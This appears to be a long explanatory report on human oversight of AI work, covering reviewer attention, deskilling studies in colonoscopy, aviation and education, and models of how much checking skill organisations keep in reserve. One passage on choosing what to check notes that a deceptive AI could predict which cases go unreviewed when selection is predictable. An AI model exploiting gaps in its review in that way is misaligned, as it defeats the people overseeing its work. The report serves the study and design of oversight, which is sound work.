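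A reviewer can also write a reason instead of making a check. In one version of Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer was told to treat claims about the drafter's reliability as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the 3 per cent figure was unverified but checked nothing. People may behave differently, but a form with the question "Are you satisfied that the data are correct?" makes it easy to answer without checking. It is better to ask which page of the original study contains the toxicity figure, because the official has to look it up or get someone else to.

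### Making the work easier to verify

In Lijo's model, an organisation can let fewer faulty drafts through by cutting κ, the time it takes to find a fault. If κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the share of faulty drafts that get through halves, to 0.42 per cent. An AI system might shorten this time by linking every figure in a report to the table it came from, or by marking what it changed in a document. Lijo predicts that such aids would help people, but has not tested them.

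In the used-car experiment, explaining how the AI reached its answer made people follow correct advice more often, in 74.6 per cent of cases instead of 69.9, but did not help them catch more of the wrong advice. They caught 37.7 per cent of it with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference well within chance. Overall accuracy rose by about three points, but only because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

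Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the written specifications. When the two agreed, people took this as confirmation and caught only 25 per cent of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5 per cent when they saw just the overall verdict. The researchers had arranged for the AI to be right equally often whether its assessments agreed or not, so agreement was no evidence of accuracy. Both assessments came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. An organisation that asks one AI system to check another should expect the same problem if the two are closely related.

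Dividing the work is more promising. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tried two kinds of help on 122 questions that an AI was unsure about. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 points on questions the AI had got right, but produced no clear gain on those it had got wrong. Giving people smaller parts of the question, without the AI's answers, did not create this imbalance. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task also had better results, although they may have differed in other ways. But somebody has to divide the task well, and nobody may be responsible for mistakes in how the parts fit together.

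### Shorter sessions and fewer decisions

If people stop paying attention after many decisions, one remedy is to give them fewer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks and sharing long jobs among several people. Rest alone would not be enough, since even people early in a session approved about five out of six dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Rotation also costs money, because more people need training, and whoever takes over a case halfway through knows less about it.

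Mitchell and colleagues would also let an agent finish a sensible unit of work and then present all its changes together, instead of asking about each step. This fits the finding that users of Anthropic's programming agent reject its plans far more often than its individual requests. But reviewing a finished batch is too late to stop anything irreversible. People can also reduce interruptions by setting limits in advance, but Yan's experiment suggests that this does not make them careful about the remaining requests.

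People also dislike having to check everything. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades, where a decision could matter most to a student. The researchers recorded participants' opinions of these approaches but did not measure which one found the most errors.

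### Choosing what to check

The threshold in Lijo's model depends heavily on how serious a mistake is. Suppose 1 per cent of an AI's drafts are faulty and the checking and repair times are as before. If a missed fault wastes one hour, nobody should check. If it wastes 100 hours, each draft should get about 12 minutes of checking. Requiring the same approval for every document will spend too much time on the first kind and too little on the second.

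When drafts are equally important, though, the model predicts that a reviewer will find more faults by checking all of them briefly than by checking a few closely. With an hour for thirty similar drafts, she would find a third of the faults by giving each two minutes, but only about 15 per cent by giving five of them 12 minutes each. This applies to work in which she can start finding faults at once, but not to a long safety report that she has to read for an hour before she can judge any of it.

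Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, consider a company that uses AI to predict the answers to many survey questions and can afford to collect only some human answers. The best number of human answers for each question is proportional to the square root of its importance times its difficulty, divided by the cost of an answer. Difficulty means how much people's answers vary in ways the AI's prediction doesn't explain. All else equal, a question that is four times as important should therefore get twice as many human answers.

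The company doesn't know the difficulty of each question beforehand, so Ye and colleagues devised a method that estimates it as the answers come in. In a simulation, the method needed up to 22.7 per cent fewer human answers than dividing the budget equally, but on a real survey with 68 questions it needed only up to 4.5 per cent fewer. Adjusting the allocation saves little when the questions are fairly similar. The method produces accurate averages but does not correct individual errors, so it suits an audit better than a final check on a dangerous chemical.

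Choosing cases for human review by importance requires someone to know in advance which cases are important. If the selection is predictable, a careless or deceptive AI could also predict which cases nobody will check. Some checks should therefore be random and include cases that seem trivial.

### Monitoring reviewers and separating roles

Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to watch for signs that review is failing, such as shorter review times on more complex work or fewer requests for evidence as the stakes rise. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. Planted errors give direct evidence of whether a reviewer catches mistakes. Review times and requests for evidence are easy to fake, because a reviewer who knows that her manager counts her questions can ask more of them without reading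 the answers.

The three researchers acknowledge this danger. They also acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes. One partial remedy would be to report results by team and keep them out of individual appraisals.

Mitchell and colleagues propose separating roles because someone who needs an agent's code to finish a project has a reason to approve it. A different person should review the code, and the employer should not reward that person for the number of approvals. The independent reviewer will usually know less about what the code is for. Mitchell and colleagues argue that role separation, breaks and planted errors have an advantage over warnings and training because these measures don't rely on tired people noticing their own tiredness. They recommend combining several measures but have not tested the combination.

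### Removing an empty approval

None of this would help the second official in the pesticide example, who knows no toxicology and has two minutes for each report. A pause would give him more time and a break would leave him less tired, but he still couldn't judge the reports. The agency could train him or replace him with someone qualified. If it won't do either, it should consider no longer requiring his approval.

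Keeping the second reviewer's approval does harm even though it takes only an hour of his time. Readers believe two people have checked the report when only one has. The toxicologist may take less care if she thinks a colleague will catch what she misses, and he may get the blame for a fault he had no chance of finding. Before dropping his approval, the agency should plant some errors to test whether he does in fact catch nothing. It should also ask whether his approval serves a purpose other than accuracy, and whether the law requires it.

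The agency should make the removal public, because quietly programming its software to approve reports in his name would save him time but continue the deception. It could publish who checks which parts of a report, how many reports get a full review and how many errors the audits find. Anthropic did something similar when it published the test results behind its move away from manual approval, though it also had a commercial interest in making its product less tiresome to use.

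He could then spend his hour comparing the toxicity figures in a report with the original tables, which takes no knowledge of toxicology. He could also record the errors that the toxicologist finds and look for patterns. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks across many outputs and changes the AI system or how people use it. If the system keeps confusing two units of measurement, fixing the system once saves reviewers from having to catch the error in every report.

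The agency loses no protection when it drops an approval that catches nothing, but the toxicologist does find faults. On the figures in Lijo's example, the agency would need 352 clean reports before it could do without her. At thirty reports a month, that would take almost a year, and a major update to the AI system would be a good reason to restart the count.

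## Do people lose skill when AI does the work?

A toxicologist who lets an AI system read studies for her may get worse at reading them, and then she can no longer check its reports. This deskilling is easy to confuse with two other effects. A younger colleague who has always worked with AI may never acquire the skill, and someone who still has it may give up sooner when working without AI.

Losing a skill, never learning it, and giving up early all lower a person's score on a test without AI, so a low score doesn't show which one has occurred. The difference matters because practice might restore a faded skill, while someone who never had it needs teaching, and someone who gives up early may need neither.

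### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with unaided examinations from the three months after.

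The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations done without it. The margin of error on this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

This detection rate is the share of patients who have an adenoma multiplied by the share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one. For example, if 35.5 per cent of patients have an adenoma and doctors find one in 80 per cent of those patients, the rate is 28.4 per cent. It would fall to 22.4 per cent if doctors found one in only 63 per cent of those patients, or if the doctors stayed equally good but only 28 per cent of new patients had an adenoma.

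The patients did change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers could adjust for both differences, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) thinks some differences between the two groups probably remain.

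Even if the doctors did miss more adenomas, they may have searched less carefully rather than lost the ability to see them. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that busier and more tired doctors might find fewer. It would help to know how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, but the researchers had no data on this.

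Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, which mostly describes effort. They also argue that ordinary changes in skill over time should not have distorted the result, because the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months. The same reasoning makes a real loss of skill within three months less likely.

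Deskilling does not easily explain another of their results. When the software was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which was also less than before it arrived. Such software has raised detection in most randomised trials, so the lower rate suggests that the patients or the pace of work had changed, though this smaller fall could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI exaggerate its benefit.

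In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the work, which they call "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts the software to spot growths might concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding how to treat each growth. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is off or wrong. Budzyń and two of his co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

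### Later colonoscopy studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Across 5,013 examinations, the researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

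| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after giving up AI than before starting. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a possible fall to about 23 per cent. AI had not helped them, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning. Their examinations after AI took place, on average, about 17 months later than those before it, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss of skill.

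The two studies may also both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, deskilling looks more like a habit of relying on AI than a loss of ability.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues is closer to the Polish one because its doctors worked both with and without AI over the same three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of their patients before the study kept improving in unaided examinations, and the others showed no significant change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) welcomes these results but notes that they come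 from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system.

The evidence for deskilling in medicine is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. None of the three colonoscopy studies randomly assigned some doctors to use AI for months and others to work without it, which would be the best way to settle the question.

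### Pilots and accountants

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that automation had left pilots' manual control largely intact. It had done more harm to their thinking skills, including keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Their minds also wandered more.

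This differs from Bainbridge's account, in which manual skill fades too, and the evidence on manual skill is mixed. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his co-authors cite a later study in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual flying. For people who review AI's work, though, the result about thinking is what matters. A toxicologist checking a report has no controls to handle, and her job is almost entirely to diagnose faults and decide what to do about them.

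Office workers can lose skills as well. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an automated system that did not use AI. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a clearer case of deskilling than the colonoscopy study because forgetting how to do a task is hard to explain by tiredness or a change in the work. The accountants had also used their system for more than a decade, compared with three months in the colonoscopy study.

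### Never learning the skill

To find out whether AI stops people from acquiring a skill, researchers need to compare people who learned with AI to similar people who learned without it. The Norwegian study had no such comparison group, so it can't show whether the less experienced doctors would have learned more without AI.

Shen and Tamkin, two researchers at Anthropic, published a randomised trial in January 2026. As Scientific American reports, they gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group did especially badly on questions that required finding errors in code.

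People need that skill to review an AI agent's code, so those who learn to program mainly by delegating to AI may be poorly prepared to supervise it. But the trial was small and measured what people learned from one exercise. An engineer who learns less from each task could still catch up if AI lets her do many more tasks, or if she studies the code when she needs to.

In a longer experiment, Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, while they practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experiment ran for a semester with about 1,000 students. Students with unrestricted access did 48 per cent better on the practice problems but 17 per cent worse on an exam without AI. The harm was smaller for students who used a version designed as a tutor, which supported their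 own work on a problem. So the damage seems to depend partly on how people use AI.

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same effect among students who had not been assigned to use AI. They analysed 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online mathematics course, covering 2015 to 2025. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer within seconds, but it is much harder to give a chatbot a problem that involves moving points on an interactive graph. If students were using AI to avoid work, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

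Over eleven quarters, relative time on word problems fell by 27 per cent among college students, 31 per cent among high-school students and 9 per cent among middle-school students. It showed no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who probably had less freedom to use chatbots. In a related placement test for college students, time spent on word problems fell on unsupervised tests but not on supervised ones, so students had not simply become faster at these problems.

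Students also seem to have learned less. In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would lower a student's chance of a correct answer from 60 per cent to about 53 per cent. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 per cent, presumably because students could ask a chatbot.

The result about learning is less certain than the result about time. It rests on fewer than 7,000 answers, and the margin of error runs from a 2 per cent fall to a 44 per cent fall. Nobody recorded which students had used AI. If students were also becoming worse readers for some other reason, that would hurt them more on word problems than on graphs. Even so, the result agrees with Bastani's experiment, which avoids these problems because the researchers controlled who had AI.

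### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short session with AI affects what people do immediately afterwards. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomised experiments. One group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5, which already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone had to do three more problems alone. The control group worked without AI throughout.

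Participants could skip any problem. They knew that their pay did not depend on their answers and that there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Results on the last three problems | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
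| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

These differences are striking for sessions of only 10 to 15 minutes, but the largest, in the first experiment, is unreliable. Liu and colleagues wanted to exclude people who could not do fractions, so they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People in the AI group could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. The researchers excluded 26 per cent of the control group and only 3 per cent of the AI group, which left more people who were weak at fractions in the AI group.

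Excluding 43 people from the control group could account for the whole gap. If they had stayed and failed all three final problems, the control group would have solved about 54 per cent of those problems, less than the AI group did. They probably would not all have failed, but people who can't solve three of 12 fraction problems would not have done well.

Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and fixed it in the second experiment. Everyone began with three easy problems without AI, and the researchers excluded those who solved none. This time they excluded 12 per cent of the AI group and 13 per cent of the control group. They also gave the control group a panel of worked examples and took it away before the final problems, so that both groups lost a source of help. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant. The gap was about as large among people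 who had solved all three opening problems.

The difference in skipping was not statistically significant in this experiment, so the evidence that people gave up sooner comes mainly from the reading experiment, in which participants answered questions about pairs of short texts. Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time.

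Giving up explains only part of the harm. In the second experiment, the AI group solved about 79 per cent of the problems they attempted, and the control group solved 83 per cent. One likely reason is that the control group had more practice. They had just worked through 11 fraction problems by hand, and one of the three final problems repeated one of those. If so, part of the effect is a failure to learn, as in Shen and Tamkin's trial, rather than a loss of existing skill. Missed practice is a weaker explanation for the reading results, because answering five questions improves few people's reading.

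The harm was concentrated among people who used the AI to get answers. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly done this. These people solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, much like the control group.

Participants chose how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that asking for hints is safe and asking for answers is not. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that the pattern may not be causal. The 12 per cent who reported not using the AI at all solved 89 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent in the control group. Not using the AI can't have taught them fractions, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been weaker or less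 interested. The groups did not differ significantly on the three problems at the start, but those were too easy to reveal much about who would manage the harder ones.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people might give up sooner. AI may change how long people expect a problem to take, so that five minutes of unaided work feels unreasonable. It may also keep them from finding out what they can do alone. Both are plausible, but the experiments tested neither. Annoyance at losing a helpful tool halfway through would have the same effect, and would probably not last long. Nobody checked whether participants were still more likely to give up an hour later.

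### Will AI make people less capable in general?

Apart from the school trial, these experiments took minutes, and the participants in Liu's had nothing at stake. A doctor whose patient may have cancer has much stronger reasons to persist than someone earning a few dollars for an online survey. The field evidence from workplaces is sparse and contradictory. One of the most widely publicised studies is weaker still. It measured brain activity in 54 people writing essays and found the least connectivity between brain regions in those using an AI model. Margondai and colleagues treat it as suggestive at most, partly because a published comment has documented problems with the analysis.

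They also point out that earlier technologies did not bring the general decline people feared. Two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. An analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults found that those who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Hardly anyone thinks writing has made people less intelligent, though Plato worried that it would weaken memory.

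The evidence on older adults offers limited reassurance, because people whose minds are failing may stop using computers. The calculator studies are better evidence, but a student with a calculator still has to work out which calculation a word problem requires. A chatbot does that part too, which may be why the time students spent on word problems fell so sharply. Margondai and colleagues similarly argue that earlier tools took over storage and calculation, while generative AI takes over composing the thought itself. They present this as a hypothesis with limited support so far.

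People can also lose a particular skill without becoming less capable overall. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline in it over three years, though many of them presumably still reach their destinations. Whether AI damages thinking in general is therefore a separate question from whether a doctor who uses it gets worse at spotting adenomas, and evidence about one doesn't settle the other.

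### Which losses matter, and to whom?

Forgetting a routine accounting task does no harm while the software works. When the software fails or the company replaces it, the lost skill becomes expensive, mostly for the company. In colonoscopy, the harm falls on the patient. If the Polish doctors really did get worse at working without AI, patients whose appointments fell on a day when it was off received worse care, and none of them could have known.

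Some skills matter because other skills depend on them. An adult who gets slower at fractions can use a calculator, but Liu and colleagues argue that a child who never masters them will struggle to learn algebra. This is a reason to worry more about deskilling in schools than in offices, though much of the public discussion is about professionals.

In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara says that senior engineers can often work faster and better with AI, but that it can harm junior colleagues, who learn by working alongside experts. An employer may not notice for years, because the senior engineers' output rises immediately and the shortage of people to replace them appears only when they retire. Workers can also lose income without losing skill if AI lets people with little training do the same job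 for less pay.

Kevin Crowston of Syracuse University suggests in the same article that society should treat some skills as "non-negotiable", such as verifying a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information, because people must be able to account for their actions. People also need these skills to check AI's work, so losing them is worse than losing a skill that AI merely replaces. Someone who can no longer recognise mistakes may believe there aren't any, whereas she would know she needed help if she had forgotten how to do a task.

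The toxicologist could safely forget how to format a reference list, but if she forgets how to tell a sound animal study from a flawed one, the farm workers who spray the pesticide are at risk. The agency might not find out for a long time, because she would still be approving reports and most of them would still be right.

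## How much skill must be kept in reserve, and what keeps it?

Suppose the pesticide agency buys an automated checker that finds errors in AI-written reports, and three years later the checker stops working. Under the agency's emergency plan, the toxicologists go back to checking every report themselves. They used to do this daily, but nobody has tested whether they still can.

Gan and Gan's September 2026 mathematical model of this situation deals with verification capacity, which is people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated check.

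### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

The model measures a reviewer's skill by the square of their sensitivity (d′), which is added to the square of the checker's d′. Without a checker, reviewers with a d′ of 1 who tolerate false alarms on 5 per cent of sound reports catch 26 per cent of errors. Training that doubles the square of their d′ raises this to 41 per cent.

The same training raises the share of errors caught from 56 to 66 per cent with a weak checker, but only from 99.3 to 99.5 per cent with an excellent one. While the excellent checker works, the training prevents very few additional errors, so an organisation that weighs this benefit against the cost will buy less training.

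Gan and Gan follow such an organisation over many periods. It loses 15 per cent of its skill each period and can replace it by leaving some routine work to people as practice or by paying for separate training. The checker is unavailable a fifth of the time. The table shows what happens when it fails after working for a long time.

| | Weakest checker | Intermediate checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
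| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | none |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

People with no specialised training would catch 12.6 per cent, so the organisation with the best checker has little reserve left. It starts rebuilding at once, and within ten periods the gap between best and worst shrinks from more than 50 percentage points to 6. Recovery is quick partly because training in this version of the model takes effect in the next period.

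These figures come from a calculation that uses made-up costs and rates of skill loss. The direction of the effect is better supported. Gan and Gan prove, in a simpler two-period version, that a better checker never leads the organisation to invest more in skill, provided that the better checker makes extra skill less useful while it is working. In their model, this condition always holds if reviewers tolerate false alarms on more than about 2.3 per cent of sound work. It could fail in practice. For example, if only a good toxicologist can interpret the checker's warnings, a better checker might make her skill more valuable.

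In the model, nobody is careless, and the organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears the full consequences of every missed error. Over a long period in which the checker sometimes works and is sometimes interrupted, the organisation misses 8.8 per cent of errors with the best checker and 15.0 per cent with the weakest, so the better checker is still worth having. During interruptions alone, however, it misses 41.3 per cent with the best checker and 23.0 per cent with the weakest.

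Whether the reserve is too small therefore depends on what the organisation has promised. If the aim is the lowest total cost of training and errors, the organisation is right to let the skill lapse, unless it has told the public that people will catch at least half of all errors on any given day. In the model, keeping that promise adds nothing to the total cost with the two weaker checkers and about 15 per cent with the best one.

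An organisation that bears only part of the harm will keep even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30 per cent of the harm catches 23 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 per cent for one that bears all of it. If farm workers suffer most of the harm from a bad pesticide report, the agency's own budget is a poor guide to how many toxicologists' skills it should keep up.

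### Training that arrives too late

Gan and Gan use a short calculation to show why retraining people only after the checker fails is not enough. Suppose an agency needs a skill level of 1 to meet its standard, loses 10 per cent of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods before new training helps. It must make decisions for this period and the next three with the skill it already has.

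If it starts at 1, its skill falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have 1 left in the last of the four periods, it must start with

1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

If a share *q* of skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods to take effect, a team that needs skill *K* throughout must start with *K*/*q*^(*L* − 1). Under the baseline in Gan and Gan's illustration, a team that can just catch 90 per cent of errors in the first period would catch about 81 per cent in the fourth.

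If training took eight periods, the agency would need to start with 2.09. Staff turnover also raises the requirement. If departing staff take a tenth of the team's skill each period, 81 per cent remains instead of 90, and the four-period requirement rises to 1.88.

The agency needs a smaller reserve if trainees will soon qualify. For example, if a group that will add 0.3 qualifies next period, the agency can start with about 1.04. It also needs a smaller reserve if the practice of checking reports by hand during the breakdown keeps skill from fading.

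The reserve the agency needs depends more on how long each of the checker's outages lasts than on its average availability. A checker that breaks down one day in every five and one that breaks down once a year for ten weeks are both out of action about a fifth of the time. The toxicologists forget very little in a day, but for a ten-week outage the agency may need both a reserve of skill and a way to rebuild it.

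### Objecting more, or waiting

During a breakdown, reviewers can also catch more errors by objecting more readily. If the organisation with the best checker accepts false alarms on 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5, it catches 50.6 per cent of errors at the start of the breakdown instead of 21.5. A team that wants to catch 90 per cent of errors needs about half as much skill at the higher false-alarm rate.

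The drawback is that the agency holds up 200 of every 1,000 sound reports instead of 50. It should hold them rather than have tired reviewers rewrite and perhaps spoil them. At the extreme, the agency publishes nothing until the checker is back. A pesticide report can often wait a few weeks, but a flight crew can't postpone landing until the autopilot is repaired.

A second automated checker may be a better reserve than people if it does not share the first one's faults. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation can then need little or no human reserve.

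These measures help only once somebody notices that the checker has failed. For example, a checker may keep approving reports on a new class of chemicals that it cannot assess. Gan and Gan recommend testing the checker itself on fresh cases from current work, so that a fall in its d′ reveals the problem.

### What reactor operators and pilots have to do

Nuclear power and aviation have long required people to practise. Under the US rules in eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, a power-reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to the job.

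Operators also take an operating test every year and follow a continuing training programme. They practise some events annually, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years, including a malfunction of an automatic control system. They can practise on a simulator if it behaves like their plant and has a similar layout of controls. These rules may change, because NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists the section on operators' licences as under revision.

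The shift requirement alone would be weak, because an operator can spend a whole quarter's shifts watching a plant that runs perfectly, which is the situation that worried Bainbridge. Combining it with drills and a test is sensible. The drills give operators practice that quiet shifts don't, and the test shows whether they have kept the skill.

Airline pilots in the United States must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or in a simulator, within the past 90 days, according to eCFR's *Pilot qualification*. A pilot who misses the deadline has to make three more under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. But the rule doesn't specify how much of each flight the pilot must fly by hand, and it doesn't cover the time between takeoff and landing.

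In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly manually. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reports that the FAA did not know whether airlines had done so. Of nine airlines, only two had analysed how often their pilots used the autopilot. FAA officials estimated that automation was in use 90 per cent of the time, but had no industry-wide data to support the figure.

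Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One restricted it to "low-threat" environments, but its managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely or never flew in such environments. Practice was also scarce in training. A pilot who conducted official evaluations said most of the pilots he tested turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making mistakes while being graded.

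Asking pilots how much they practised would not have solved the problem. The audit cites a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80 per cent of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores on different manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the FAA's standard of 4.

The FAA replied that a new rule would require more manual flying in training. Its *Flightpath Management* (2022) also advised airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights, but this advice is not binding.

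Gan and Gan cite a simulator study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total experience or time since flight school. The researchers did not control who practised, so better pilots may have flown more. Still, the result gives some support to a rule that counts practice in the past 90 days instead of over a whole career.

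### Practice for research groups and public bodies

A research group could copy the reactor rules on a small scale. Once a month, each member would review an analysis without AI and then learn which errors they had missed. Gan and Gan suggest planting errors such as a sign mistake, an unsuitable statistical test, or test data in a model's training data. The group would set a minimum number of reviews and a periodic test. Anyone who fell below the minimum would work with a colleague for a while before reviewing alone again.

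The pesticide agency could also switch its checker off for a day without warning the toxicologists. If it held all that day's reports until the checker had gone over them, the exercise would put nobody at risk. It would show how many errors the toxicologists catch and how long they take. Speed matters because a reserve that needs three weeks to assess an urgent report may be useless.

It is important that drills come as a surprise. The 2016 audit describes a NASA study in which pilots faced abnormal events both in the predictable form common in airline training and in less predictable conditions. Their training practice did not seem to carry over well to the less predictable conditions. Similarly, if an agency announces its annual drill and always plants a misplaced decimal point, its staff will get good at finding that error but may not learn to catch others.

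Simulation can work better than ordinary experience for some skills. Gan and Gan cite a review by McGaghie and colleagues, which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional medical training. Deliberate practice means working repeatedly on a particular weakness and getting feedback each time. Someone who approves thirty reports a day gets plenty of repetition but may never learn which faults she missed.

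Redoing solved problems is an easy way to provide that feedback. A doctoral student can try to prove a known theorem, or reanalyse the data from a published study, and compare her work with the original. But someone has already framed these problems, so learning to decide which question to ask, or to notice that the data cannot answer it, takes practice on unfinished work.

Apprenticeship provides that practice, since a junior researcher does part of a live project while an expert corrects her. This takes the expert's time and slows the project, but it also trains the future experts on whom the reserve depends.

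An organisation also has to keep the right kind of skill. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose by 60 per cent and its list of reviewers more than doubled. The number of area chairs, who weigh up the reviews and help make the decisions, rose by only 32 per cent. The conference therefore had fewer area chairs per submission, though a count of reviewers alone would have suggested spare capacity.

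Leaving practice to individuals probably won't work. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) reports a survey of 403 professional writers. Those who saw AI as a rival reported doing more to maintain their skills, while those who saw it as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction but not more skill maintenance. Writers who held both views strongly reported high skill maintenance and high productivity. The survey can't establish causation, but it suggests that people who work well with AI may see little reason to practise without it.

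The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that employers should require practice without AI, "just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot". The recommendation is sound, but the comparison overstates what aviation requires. US airlines are advised, but not required, to have pilots do this on ordinary flights, and the audit shows that such advice can fail when nobody measures whether it is followed.

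### When practice becomes make-work

An exercise usually produces something nobody needs, such as a second proof of a known theorem, but it is still training if it maintains a skill somebody will need. Once it stops maintaining such a skill, it is make-work, and if the agency still lists it as a safeguard, it is also ceremonial.

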